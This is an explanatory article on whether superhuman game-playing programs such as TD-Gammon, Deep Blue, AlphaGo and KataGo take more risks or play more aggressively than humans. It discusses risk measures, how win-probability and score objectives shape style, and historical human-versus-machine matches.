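# Do superhuman game-playing agents take more risks or play more aggressively than humans?

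## What risk and aggression mean in a game and how they are measured

Superhuman game-playing agents are computer programs that beat the strongest human players at games including chess, Go, poker and simulated car racing. Experts who study them often comment on their style as well as their strength, such as when a chess program gives up a piece for no visible return or a Go program makes moves that look slack once it has the lead. Whether these agents take more risks or attack more than humans also matters to people who want to predict what AI systems will do in contests outside games.

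A game-playing program can take more risks than a human in one sense and fewer in another, because "risk" covers several quantities that diverge when the player is a machine. A program has no nerves and no reputation to lose, which suggests that it should gamble where a human would hold back. It also calculates further than a human can, which suggests that it should play safe and win slowly, as the Go program AlphaGo did in 2017 when it beat the world's top-ranked player by half a point.

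### How the agents choose moves

A game-playing program's value estimate is a number for how good a position is for one side. The usual unit in chess is the centipawn, a hundredth of a pawn, so +100 means an advantage worth about one pawn. Many newer programs estimate the probability of winning instead. In a search, the program looks ahead by trying a move, then the possible replies, then its own answers to those, and applies the value estimate to the position at the end of each line.

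Programmers once wrote the value estimate by hand, but most strong agents now learn it, often through self-play, in which an agent improves by playing copies or earlier versions of itself. Both approaches persist in chess, according to *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (Cerioli, Lee and Servedio, 2025). AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero developed their play through self-play, while Stockfish relies on a very large search, and its modern versions add a small neural network. What an agent learns also depends on what its designers reward. Under a win-probability objective, a win by one point counts as much as a win by fifty.

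When players move at the same time or hide information from each other, there may be no single best move. Designers then often aim for an equilibrium strategy, where no player can gain by being the only one to change how they play. In rock-paper-scissors, this means choosing at random, with each option equally likely. Nobody can beat that strategy on average, but it wins nothing extra from an opponent who always plays rock. Exploitation means leaving equilibrium play to profit from a particular opponent's mistakes. Always playing paper beats the opponent who always plays rock, but it loses to anyone who notices and switches to scissors.

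### Three meanings of risk

In the strict sense, risk is outcome variance, or how widely the possible results of a move spread according to the agent's own evaluation. *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (Skinner, 2011) applies the same idea to sport, equating risk with the variance of a team's final score. A basketball team that makes half of its two-point shots and a third of its three-point shots averages one point per attempt with either, but the three-point shots have twice the variance.

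In a game that ends only in a win or a loss, two moves with the same chance of winning, p, are equally risky by this definition, because the variance of the result is p(1 − p) for both. Differences in risk between them have to be measured by the spread in the final margin or in the value estimate a few moves later, or, if the game has draws, by the share of draws. Chassy and Gobet (2020), in *Influence of Experts' Domain-specific Knowledge on Risk Taking in Adversarial Situations*, used the share of draws to rank chess openings by risk. In about 1.47 million games, those that began by advancing the king's pawn two squares (1.e4) ended in a draw 26.75% of the time, against 30.16% for the main alternatives. White won slightly more often with 1.e4 but also lost more often, 33.66% against 30.93%. Results were therefore slightly more spread out in the openings that experts have long called risky.

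Apparent risk is how dangerous a move looks to a human who cannot calculate as far ahead as the agent can. For example, moving a king into the middle of a crowded board looks reckless, but the move's outcome variance may be close to zero if the agent has checked the replies and found no danger in any of them.

A player also faces the risk of its own later errors. The same king walk might be sound for a program and foolish for a human, who would have to find a series of exact moves afterwards. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, compared positions of equal value and found that human players scored 2–3% less when it was their own turn to move than when it was the opponent's. They attribute this to the player to move having the first chance to blunder. Games between computers showed no such effect.

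*Time Pressure and Strategic Risk-Taking in Professional Chess* (Carow and Witzig, 2024) measures a move's risk by how much the difficulty of the next position depends on the opponent's reply. Carow and Witzig trained a neural network on about 2 million professional games to predict a position's difficulty, which they define as how far a strong human will fall short of the best move. To score a move, they take the opponent's five best replies, predict the difficulty of each resulting position, and compute the variance. In a game from the 2021 World Cup, Black answered a threat with a quiet pawn move that scored 23. The strongest move, a pawn thrust against the white king, scored 445. Black's move was safer by this measure but weaker by more than a pawn in the engine's evaluation. A program that always picks the strongest move would therefore score as riskier than Black here, even if it had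 no preference for risk.

### How the objective changes the choice: a worked example

Suppose a player's final margin follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation, or spread, σ. The player wins if the margin is above zero, so the probability of winning depends only on the ratio of mean to spread. It equals Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Skinner derives this rule for long games.

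A player can choose between a safe move and a bold one, first in a game where it is ahead and then in one where it is behind.

| Situation | Move | Mean margin | Spread | Ratio | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Safe | +3 | 2 | 1.5 | 93% |
| Ahead | Bold | +8 | 8 | 1.0 | 84% |
| Behind | Safe | −3 | 2 | −1.5 | 7% |
| Behind | Bold | −6 | 8 | −0.75 | 23% |

An agent that maximises its probability of winning plays the safe move when ahead, even though this lowers its average margin by five points. It would still choose the safe move if that move's mean fell to 2.1, because the ratio would stay above 1. This looks timid to a spectator who counts points. When behind, the agent plays the bold move, which loses by twice as much on average, so it looks reckless to the same spectator. An agent that maximises its average margin does the opposite. It plays the bold move when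 ahead, for an average margin of 8 instead of 3, and the safe move when behind, for an average of −3 instead of −6.

Neither agent seeks or avoids variance for its own sake. How risky or cautious they appear depends on the objective and the score, so an observer who sees only games in which a strong agent leads will see mostly cautious play.

### Aggression and exploitation

Aggression means starting fights, attacking or committing resources earlier or more often than a stated comparison group. It does not necessarily make outcomes more variable. In basketball, a team in the lead can deliberately foul an opponent, who then takes two free throws worth one point each instead of one shot worth two. Skinner calculates that the free throws have half the variance if the success rates are equal, so this aggressive act makes the result more certain. Stalling is passive, but it can help an underdog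 because a shorter game gives the better team less time to use its advantage. In chess, an attack that forces a win in ten moves has a more certain result than a slow defence of an extra pawn.

Exploitation, or playing to a particular opponent's weaknesses, is separate from both risk and aggression. Magnus Carlsen, world chess champion from 2013 to 2023, has reportedly said that he aims to choose the moves "that are most unpleasant" for his opponent. That means attacking an opponent who defends badly, but it may mean exchanging pieces and waiting against an impatient one. An agent can also attack often without exploiting anyone. For example, a poker program at equilibrium bluffs at a rate that follows from the rules and the betting, regardless of the opponent.

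### How humans take risks in games

A claim that an agent is bolder than humans needs a human baseline that specifies the group of players, their skill level and their playing conditions. Humans do not behave like either maximiser in the worked example. The leading account of how they differ is prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) gives the usual formula and parameters, in which a gain of x has value x^0.88 and a loss of x has value −2.25 · x^0.88. If we ignore the theory's further adjustment of probabilities, a person with these values would accept an even chance of losing 10 only if the other outcome were a gain of about 25 or more. The same person would take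 an even chance of losing 20 or nothing over a certain loss of 10.

Waldner and colleagues use this to simulate contests between loss-averse "humans" and AI agents that maximise expected reward. They assume this difference between the two, and they offer the model as a framework for analysis, not a prediction.

Chess data partly fit loss aversion. In about 162,000 moves from the World Cups of 2013 to 2023, Carow and Witzig found that a player who had just made an error of half a pawn or more chose a next move with about 10% more variance. Players with better positions chose somewhat safer moves, but this was statistically clear in only some samples. Less time on the clock also led to slightly safer moves. In *Risk-taking in adversarial games*, Holdaway and Vul (2021) analysed more than a billion online games with a related measure. They found that players changed their risk-taking with the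 state of the game and with the opponent, and that experts adjusted to opponents differently from novices.

But a player who cares only about winning would also take more risks when behind, as the worked example shows. Much of the dispute over human errors in chess is about this point. Regan and colleagues used strong engines to check 726,120 positions from human tournaments and recorded how much value each move lost. The average error grew as the position became more unbalanced in either direction, and it grew more steeply for the side that was behind. The effect was much weaker for computers, and almost absent when they were ahead.

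One explanation is perceptual. Half a pawn may look like a large difference in an even position but a trivial one to a player who is already three pawns ahead, much as shoppers ignore a small saving on an expensive purchase. The other explanation, which Regan and colleagues take from a 2013 student paper by L. Stedile, is rational risk-taking. A player's expected score rises with the engine's evaluation along an S-shaped curve that is steepest when the position is even. On the curve that Regan and colleagues fitted, a one-pawn slip lowers the expected score by about 18 percentage points from an even position, but by only about 9 from a lead of three pawns. Players therefore have less to lose from risky moves in unbalanced positions, and a strong engine marks some of those moves as errors even when no human opponent would have punished them.

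Regan and colleagues tested the second explanation. A rating advantage of 150 points shifts the curve by about a pawn, so if players were responding to its slope, they should play most carefully at a different point when they face much weaker or stronger opponents. Instead, they made the fewest errors in even positions whatever the opponent's rating. This favours the perception explanation, though there was little data on outrated players who were also behind.

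*A Chess Firewall at Zero?* (Regan, 2016) complicates both earlier accounts. It reported that players rated 2600 and above made large errors six times as often when the engine placed them slightly behind as when it placed them slightly ahead. A smooth curve of expected score cannot produce such a jump, and it is hard to see why a disadvantage too small to notice would upset the world's best players more than weaker ones. Regan suspects that the engine's evaluations are responsible. Engines give a value of exactly zero to many complicated positions in which both sides must repeat moves, so a player who is slightly ahead and makes a mistake may reach one of these positions and appear to have lost little. If so, some of what looks like human psychology comes from how engines evaluate positions.

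Human involvement also seems to make chess more forcing, contrary to the popular picture of an aggressive machine. In tournaments where people chose their moves with the help of chess programs, Regan and colleagues found more positions with only one good move than in games that programs of the same period played alone. A model of a 2500-rated player would have matched the engine's first choice 54.5% of the time in the games with human involvement and 50.0% of the time in the program-only games.

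The human baseline for risk-taking varies with the group and the occasion. *Risk taking in adversarial situations* (Chassy and Gobet, 2015) sorted 667,617 expert games by the players' civilisation. The boldest group used the riskiest opening strategy about 35% more often than the most conservative group.

People may also play differently because they know that the opponent is a machine. Ferraz and Houf (2026) tested this with 1,395 people in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation in a live auction*. Two players bid for a 100-point prize in steps of 5, and both paid their final bids, although only the higher bidder won. A player who has bid 95 against 100 loses 95 by stopping but only 5 by winning at 105, so bids can climb past the value of the prize. The experimenters varied what people read about the opponent separately from whom they faced, and told no one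 anything false.

When the actual opponent stayed the same, telling participants that it was or might be human raised the typical closing price by 6.7% of the prize. Telling them that it might be an AI "trained to play optimally" lowered the price by 8.8%, and calling it simply "an AI" had no detectable effect. The descriptions changed how often people raised again when already ahead, but had little effect on how they responded when behind. The stakes were pennies, the participants came from a British online panel, and each description was used in separate sessions, so other differences between sessions could have contributed. Still, a champion facing a famous program knows that it is a strong AI, so human play in such a match may be a poor baseline for how humans play each other.

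### Measures of style

Researchers rarely have an agent's own estimate of outcome variance for every move, so they count things that they can see.

| Game | What researchers count | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Pieces and pawns given up | Whether the sacrifice is sound, and whether the player had already calculated the return |
| Chess | Choice of a risky or solid opening | Everything that happens after the first moves |
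| Go | Size of the winning margin | An agent that ignores margins may win narrowly because that is safest |
| Poker | Bet sizes and frequency of bluffs | Equilibrium play can require large bets with both strong and weak hands |
| StarCraft | Time of the first attack | Speed and precision of control, which make an early attack cheaper |
| Car racing | Collisions per race | Near misses, who was at fault, and how heavily the training penalised contact |

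Differences in physical control make humans and agents particularly hard to compare in video games. *Considerations for comparing video-game AI agents with humans* points out that humans cannot match the fine timing of an agent's actions. An attack that would be a gamble for a human may therefore be routine for a program. The paper gives the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent. Even after its designers restricted it to a camera view like a human player's, AlphaStar could click on objects that human experts could not see on the screen. Canaan and colleagues (2019) doubt that any game offers a wholly fair comparison. They argue that an agent would have to be very close to human in body, mind and social setting before "human-level" meant much. A difference in attack timing shows a difference in strategy only if both sides could carry out the same attack equally well.

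### Separating style from skill

Players can show a style because most positions offer several moves of nearly equal value, and they choose among them in recognisable ways. Chess experts still dispute whether style exists, *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reports. *Karpov's Queen Sacrifices and AI* (2021) quotes Anatoly Karpov, world chess champion from 1975 to 1985, as saying, "I have no style, I simply play the right moves". *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested measures of style on 200 Go players. The best measures identified the right player about 97% of the time with the largest samples of games, but at most 24% of the time with the smallest. Many famous matches between humans and machines lasted only a handful of games, which is too few to reveal much about a player's style.

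Even among humans, measures of playing style vary with skill. In the 73,341 games that Chassy and Gobet examined, amateurs facing amateurs chose the riskier opening 56.7% of the time, while masters facing masters chose it 51.4% of the time. A program that chose it half the time would look cautious compared with the amateurs but typical compared with the masters.

Another measure moves in the opposite direction as skill increases. Cerioli and colleagues represented each chess position as a network of attacks, defences and contested squares, and used the network's largest eigenvalue, a measure of how tightly it is connected, as an index of "strategic tension". Across 1,200 games by grandmasters and 1,200 by engines, tension peaked higher in the human games but lasted longer in the engine games. Humans exchanged pieces sooner, and their positions contained a larger surplus of attacks over defences.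 Tension also rose steadily with rating among human players, from beginners to grandmasters, and in Stockfish's games as the program searched deeper. At least part of the gap between engines and grandmasters may therefore reflect greater skill rather than a taste for danger.

One way to separate style from strength is to compare humans with an engine of similar strength. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter, 2020) did this move by move for professional players, so the remaining differences could not simply reflect the engine's superiority. Another way is to test bold moves against engines that calculate tactics well. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) did this for a chess network that chooses moves without search. Human masters who reviewed its games called its style aggressive and noted frequent sacrifices for long-term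 gain. The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, but its style worked less well against the engines, which found refutations. Some of its boldest moves were therefore mistakes that human opponents had failed to punish.

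## Backgammon and chess programs before 2016

In the 1990s, chess players regarded programs as materialistic, meaning quick to take pawns and pieces and slow to give them up for a long-term advantage. Programs calculated captures and threats very well but had a reputation for weakness in closed positions, where locked pawns leave little to calculate. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) quotes Garry Kasparov, then world champion, summing up the usual advice for playing against a machine: "avoid early confrontations, play a slow game, try to out-maneuver the machine".

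The backgammon program TD-Gammon was already an exception to this pattern. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top-rated backgammon players, found that it was strongest in vague positions that call for judgment and weakest where a human could calculate the answer.

### How TD-Gammon learned

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers in opposite directions along a track. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker "hits" it and sends it back to the start. Two or more checkers on the same space, called a point, are safe and block the opponent. A player who removes all their checkers before the opponent removes any wins a gammon, which counts double.

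Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, built TD-Gammon as a neural network that learned to evaluate positions through self-play. Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, used backgammon as a test of the learning method, and Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gave the results against experts. For each position, the network estimated the chances of four results: a normal win or a gammon for either side. It chose moves for both players by picking the one with the best expected score. After each move it changed its weights, w, by this rule:

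w(t+1) − w(t) = α · [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] · Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t

Y(t) is the network's estimate at move t, and α sets the size of the correction. If the estimate rises from one move to the next, the earlier estimate was probably too low, so the rule raises it. The gradient ∇Y(k) shows how to change the weights to raise the estimate for position k, and λ, between 0 and 1, reduces the correction for older positions. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

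The first networks received only the positions of the checkers and began with random moves. Within a few thousand games they learned to hit, play safe and build points. After 200,000 games the best one equalled Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games. The stronger versions also used features that Tesauro had designed by hand to capture expert concepts.

TD-Gammon 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games in 1991 against three leading players, including the former world champions Bill Robertie and Paul Magriel. Version 2.0 lost 7 points over 38 games the next year, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against Robertie by one point. Robertie thought that the program would be the favourite against any human in a long session, because it never got tired or careless.

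Since gammons counted double in training, TD-Gammon maximised its average points and not its probability of winning.

### Slotting and splitting

TD-Gammon's best-known difference from human experts was in how it played the 1 in an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1. One option, slotting, moves a checker from the crowded 6-point to the empty 5-point, the most valuable point to own early in the game. The player leaves it there alone, hoping to add a second checker next turn. The other, splitting, moves one of the two "back checkers" at the far end of the board forward by one space. This also leaves checkers alone, but they have travelled so little that a hit loses almost no progress.

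The opponent hits the slotted checker with 15 of the 36 rolls, or 42% of the time: eleven rolls that contain a 4, two ways to roll 3-1, double 1 and double 2. A player who is hit loses 20 spaces, while an average roll moves checkers about 8. If the opponent misses after an opening 2-1, the player can complete the point with 28 of 36 rolls, according to *How to Play the Opening Rolls* (Keith, 2006). The player therefore completes the point on the next turn about 45% of the time (21/36 × 28/36), only slightly more often than the opponent hits the checker.

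Robertie (2006), in *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls*, writes that the safe split, rather than this gamble, was standard for at least 150 years before the 1970s. Then a new generation, many of them chess players, won with a style that aimed to build a wall of points as fast as possible. By the end of the decade, a player could go through a whole tournament without seeing anyone split with these rolls.

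TD-Gammon chose the split over the slot. In 1992 Robertie published an article that included the program's "rollout" of the two plays, in which it played each position to the end thousands of times with different dice. The split came out ahead. A few top players tried it and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 the slot had virtually disappeared from tournament play, according to Tesauro. The change was less complete online, where Keith found that players still slotted on 36% of 2-1 rolls and 20–24% of 4-1 and 5-1 rolls in games from 1994 to 2004, mostly between advanced players and experts.

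TD-Gammon thus took less risk than the human convention of its time, but some of its caution came from playing "back games" badly. In a back game, a player who has fallen behind holds points in the opponent's home area and waits for a chance to hit. Slotting leads to more of these games, so early programs, which misplayed them, undervalued it. Robertie reports that all the slotting plays gained value as later programs improved at back games. Slotting became the preferred play for 2-1, but it remained slightly worse for 5-1 and clearly wrong for 4-1, where the 4 brings a spare checker to a space from which 30 of the 36 possible next rolls make a good point anyway.

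Keith gives the results of rollouts by a later program, GNU Backgammon. The last column here is the variance of the final score, calculated from the rates of single, double and triple wins and losses.

| Opening roll | Play | Games won | Average points | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | Slot | 50.6% | +0.009 | 1.92 |
| 2-1 | Split | 50.0% | +0.005 | 1.86 |
| 4-1 | Slot | 50.0% | −0.006 | 1.94 |
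| 4-1 | Split | 49.8% | +0.002 | 1.88 |
| 5-1 | Slot | 49.8% | −0.003 | 1.88 |
| 5-1 | Split | 50.1% | +0.006 | 1.85 |

The slot is riskier in the strict sense, but only by 2–3%. A 42% chance of an immediate setback barely widens the spread of final results, because the player has plenty of time to recover and later dice rolls matter much more. The table also shows that the best play can depend on the agent's objective. With 4-1, the slot wins slightly more games but loses more gammons, so an agent that maximised its probability of winning would slot, while one that maximised its average points would split.

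Computer analysis favoured splitting the back checkers with an opening 5-2, a play that humans thought too dangerous. None of the sixteen experts Robertie surveyed in 1984 chose it. After the split, a double 5 from the opponent would be devastating, but it comes up only once in 36 rolls. In Keith's rollouts, the split did slightly better than the experts' choice and had lower variance (1.85 against 1.93). The experts seem to have given too much weight to that one memorable roll.

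Woolsey called TD-Gammon's judgment of when to play boldly and when to play safe "nothing short of phenomenal", so the program was not simply a cautious player. That judgment was harder to copy than an opening move. Nextgammon's *Lesson 5* recalls that players who adopted the programs' openings soon began making serious mistakes elsewhere.

### Deep Blue's restraint

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, relied on search and on chess knowledge supplied by people. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built it, credit its special-purpose chips, deeper search of selected lines, complex evaluation function and database of grandmaster games. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version in 1996 with three wins, two draws and one loss. Before the rematch, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked full-time on the machine's chess knowledge,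 and Tesauro helped tune its evaluation with methods from his work on neural networks. Kasparov "wasn't able to use the same tricks he used in 1996", Campbell said in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today*.

In the first game of the rematch, Deep Blue played as Kasparov expected. He built a small advantage with quiet moves, and the machine suddenly opened the position. Kasparov then gave up a rook for a minor piece and a pawn, an imbalance that programs judged poorly, and won without any of his pieces crossing the middle of the board.

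In the second game, Kasparov chose a passive line of the Ruy Lopez opening that he hoped was missing from Deep Blue's database, according to Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich in *A new era*. By move 36, Deep Blue could have invaded with its queen and won two pawns, but this would have given Kasparov active play. Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, describes such "poisoned" pawns as one of Kasparov's usual baits for programs, and the grandmaster John Nunn noted that most programs of the time took these two. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns and moved its bishop to e4, which blocked Kasparov's counterplay. Kasparov lost, and wrote afterwards that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger". He also suggested that a human had intervened.

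Schaeffer and Plaat explain Deep Blue's choice of the bishop move through its search, without assuming caution or a hidden grandmaster. Deep Blue first rated the queen move highest, but its evaluation of that move fell as it searched deeper. After about 15 minutes instead of the usual three, it found that the bishop move kept the material gains without allowing counterplay. Later in the same game, it missed that Kasparov could force a draw by endless checks, because the sequence was slightly too long for its search. Kasparov also missed the draw and resigned.

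Kasparov was still unconvinced decades later. In *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, he told the chess journalist Peter Doggers that he had asked IBM to show him an evaluation low enough to justify refusing the pawns, and that he never received one. Modern engines make the episode look less mysterious. They also choose Deep Blue's move, but, as Silver showed, they rate the queen move as strong too if White follows it with the same bishop move instead of taking pawns.

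### The knight sacrifice of game 6

The boldest move of the match came in the last game, with the score level. Kasparov played the Caro-Kann, a solid defence that he rarely used, and on move 7 he advanced a pawn to attack a white knight. Deep Blue sacrificed the knight for a pawn on e6, which trapped Kasparov's king in the centre. Kasparov resigned after 19 moves.

Deep Blue took this sacrifice from its opening book rather than calculating it during the game. The move was a known reply from earlier games, and the match commentator Seirawan wrote in *1997 Rematch* that the machine "was told to sacrifice a Knight". Benjamin and Feng-hsiung Hsu, the machine's main designer, both said the move had been in the book for weeks. Miguel Illescas, another grandmaster on the team, once suggested that they had prepared the position that morning, but he later deferred to Benjamin's account when Doggers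 asked him about it.

Why Kasparov allowed the sacrifice is less clear. Schaeffer and Plaat think he played two familiar moves in the wrong order. Kasparov told Doggers, "I just believed it would never take on e6", which suggests he was relying on the old view that chess programs are reluctant to give up material.

Kasparov left known theory on move 11, and Deep Blue then opened lines on the queen's side and won his queen for a rook and a bishop. Seirawan thought Kasparov's best practical chance had been to let Deep Blue win material in this way, but under better conditions. He believed it would have accepted even a trade that helped Kasparov, because winning material was among its highest priorities.

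### How anti-computer play fared

Kasparov wrote that his strategy had worked perfectly only in the first game, though it still had some success later. Nunn observed that Kasparov aimed for a blocked centre in game 4. Kasparov then sacrificed a pawn and missed at least one win. He also had the better position at some point in games 3 and 5, but all three games were drawn. Schaeffer and Plaat believed that he had played the better chess overall.

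But quiet play took Kasparov away from his own strengths. He told Doggers that he had tried to play like Tigran Petrosian, an earlier champion famous for defence. The match is a poor human baseline for aggression because Kasparov, one of the most attacking champions in history, had decided in advance to hold back.

Similar methods worked for a few more years. In 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, Kasparov's successor, drew an eight-game match with the program Deep Fritz. He won two games with patient play and lost one after sacrificing a piece to attack. According to Kasparov, the contest between humans and machines was over by 2005 or 2006.

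### Borrowed style and small samples

Deep Blue's moves are weak evidence about how machines play without human guidance. The weight it gave to material came from values that people had chosen, and its most famous sacrifice came from an opening book that people had compiled. AlphaZero, two decades later, learned to sacrifice on its own. The full Deep Blue machine also played only twelve match games against Kasparov, six of them in its final form, before IBM retired it.

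TD-Gammon also played too few games against humans to support firm conclusions. The variance is about 1.9 per game, so the total score over 40 games has a standard deviation of almost 9 points, and more when players can double the stakes. A one-point loss to Robertie therefore cannot show which side was stronger. The three disputed rolls start only one game in five, and TD-Gammon would have moved first in about half of its 129 games against experts, so it would have faced the choice between slot and split about 13 times.

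The case for splitting rested instead on rollouts, in which the program played both sides and its weakness in back games affected the result. The rollouts were also noisy. If the true difference for 4-1 is as small as in Keith's figures, detecting it by simply averaging results would take about 200,000 games with each play, while a typical rollout in the early 1990s had several thousand.

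## Go programs from AlphaGo to KataGo, 2016 to 2026

AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, maximised its probability of winning, whatever the margin. This was a simpler objective than that of TD-Gammon, which counted some wins double, or Deep Blue, which put a value on every piece. AlphaGo's objective explains much of what experts found strange about its play, including why it gave points away when it was ahead.

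In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. They surround territory and capture enemy stones by enclosing them, and the player with more points at the end wins. Black moves first, so White receives compensation points, called komi. Komi is typically 7.5, and the half point prevents a draw.

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, the 18-time world champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, and the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017. Programs have since become so strong that serious matches against humans need a handicap.

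### How AlphaGo chose moves

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) compares the two parts of a superhuman Go program to a human player's intuition and simulation. The intuition comes from a policy network, a neural network that gives each possible move a probability. DeepMind trained AlphaGo's first policy network to predict the human's move in about 30 million positions from human games. A separate value network learned from self-play to estimate the probability of winning from a position.

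The search combined the two. At each step it explored the move with the highest total of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average win probability the search has found for the move so far, and P is the probability the policy network gives it. N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried this move there, and c is a constant. The second term steers the search towards moves that have a high P but have not been tried much. It shrinks as n grows, so the choice eventually depends mostly on Q. When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move that the search had tried most often.

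The formula does not include the size of the win, so when AlphaGo is ahead, it gives up points for even a slightly better chance of winning. Late in a game that it is winning easily, several moves may all win more than 99% of the time. The differences between their estimated win rates are then mostly noise, so AlphaGo may pick a move that loses points without improving its chance of winning.

Spectators called such moves "slack". The 2016 games against Lee had no final margins because they all ended in resignation. AlphaGo won its first game against Ke Jie by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, explained at the press conference that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, not its margin. According to VentureBeat, he said it takes "the most certain path to victory, with less risk".

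"Risk" here means the chance of losing. AlphaGo gave up points to reduce that chance, like the safe player in the worked example on objectives, so the narrow result is weak evidence that Ke Jie came close to winning. Nate Morse, a Go teacher and streamer, said in a 2026 interview with the game designer Frank Lantz that Ke had no real chance in any of the games, although many people at the time thought he did.

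### Move 37

AlphaGo's most famous move was move 37 of its second game against Lee. It was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge. Players learn to do this on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth. In an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, recalls that some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake.

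Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. This number measures how unusual the move was, which is separate from how risky it was. It is an estimate of human behaviour, like P in the search formula, while Q is the program's estimate of whether the move would win. Google gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to AlphaGo's only defeat of the match.

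The formula also shows why rare moves are a problem for this kind of search. If two moves have the same Q, the search keeps P/(1 + n) roughly equal between them. A move with P of 1 in 10,000 therefore gets its first trial only after a move with P of 30% has had about 3,000. AlphaGo had time for that when choosing its own next move. Hassabis said during the match that it evaluated 10,000 positions a second, and it usually took over a minute, which allows some 600,000 evaluations. But the search has to divide these among millions of possible continuations, so an unlikely reply several moves ahead may get almost none. Hassabis said afterwards that AlphaGo had given Lee's move 78 an extremely small probability.

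Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who commentated on the match, said after the second game that AlphaGo had made "dangerous looking moves, but managed to make them work", according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. He was describing how risky the moves looked to a human expert. AlphaGo's own estimate of its chances rose steadily through the second half of that game, while the professional commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead.

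### Calm against Fan Hui, fighting against Lee Sedol

The British Go Association also noted that AlphaGo had played "relatively calmly" against Fan Hui, but played much more aggressively in the first game against Lee, starting a fight early.

DeepMind had improved the program in the five months between the matches, so the change could reflect greater strength. It could also reflect the change of opponent, since Lee was famous for fighting. In the third game he built a loose framework of stones to lure AlphaGo in and attack it, and Redmond called the result a powerful fighting game, true to Lee's style. A program that responds well to such an attack will look aggressive even if it didn't start the fight. AlphaGo had no setting for a particular opponent, so it was not targeting Lee's weaknesses. With one match against each player and no count of who started each fight, the contrast is an observer's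 impression and doesn't establish whether AlphaGo attacked more than a human would have.

In the fourth game, AlphaGo was losing after Lee's move 78 broke up its large centre, and it played several strange moves that lost points. The association's report suggests that these moves were meant "to test Lee". He answered them accurately although he was short of time, and AlphaGo resigned.

An agent that maximizes only its chance of winning should gamble when it is behind, and in a sense AlphaGo did. But a good gamble has to give the opponent a hard problem. When AlphaGo estimated a low chance of winning for every move, small errors in those estimates could decide which move it chose, and it had no reason to protect its remaining points. It might then rate a move that works only if the opponent ignores an obvious threat slightly above a sound one. A human professional in the same position would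 usually try to complicate the game without giving away points that might still matter.

### KataGo's score term

David Wu released KataGo in 2019 and still leads the open-source project. The program estimates the final score as well as the probability of winning. Morse says this made it much more useful for study than earlier programs, because Go players judge a game by counting points. KataGo also uses the score estimate to choose its moves.

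Wu's 2019 description of the program gives the value of a final result as the sum of two terms. The first is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second depends on the winning or losing margin, x:

c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

Here b is the width of the board, 19, and c sets how much the score matters. At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the score it currently expects. The curve is steepest around x₀, so an extra point always has some value, even in a game that is nearly won or lost, but each further point gained adds less.

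With c at 0.5, the value Wu used to illustrate the formula, gaining one point over the expected score is worth as much as raising the probability of winning by 0.8 percentage points. Five points are worth about 4 percentage points, and twenty about 13. KataGo will accept a slightly lower chance of winning in exchange for enough points, which AlphaGo never did. The score term also breaks the tie when several moves all win, and Morse writes that "KataGo is no longer slack."

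The effect of a score term on risk depends on whether the program is ahead. A program that is ahead has some reason to keep playing for points when one that maximised only its chance of winning would play safe. If it is behind, the score term gives it some reason to limit the size of the loss, and so to turn down a gamble that usually loses points.

In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) tried another way to make a program play for points. Their network estimates how the chance of winning would change if one player received bonus points. An agent that is far ahead can then act as if its lead were smaller and keep trying to extend it. The researchers trained a superhuman player for the small 9×9 board and used it to play with handicaps and to recover from bad positions against weak opponents.

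### Handicap mode

In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and places two or more stones before White's first move. White starts far behind and has to rely on Black's mistakes. A program trained only on even games against itself is poorly prepared for this, because its opponent in those games seldom makes large mistakes.

KataGo's handicap mode deals with the problem by changing the opponent that the program assumes it faces. Wu trained KataGo partly on games between copies with unequal amounts of search. In Morse's example, one copy examines 800 continuations, or "playouts", per move and the other examines 50. The copy with more search learns which moves the other is likely to misread, and the copy with less learns to avoid trouble. The setting is called "playout doubling advantage" because it counts how many times the opponent's search would have to double to match KataGo's, which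 is four times in Morse's example.

Turning the setting up makes the same program play more aggressively. In Morse's words, it will "bully opponents more", because it now plays as if they will miss replies that an equal opponent would find. The rules, the position and KataGo's skill stay the same, so the level of aggression cannot be a fixed trait of the agent.

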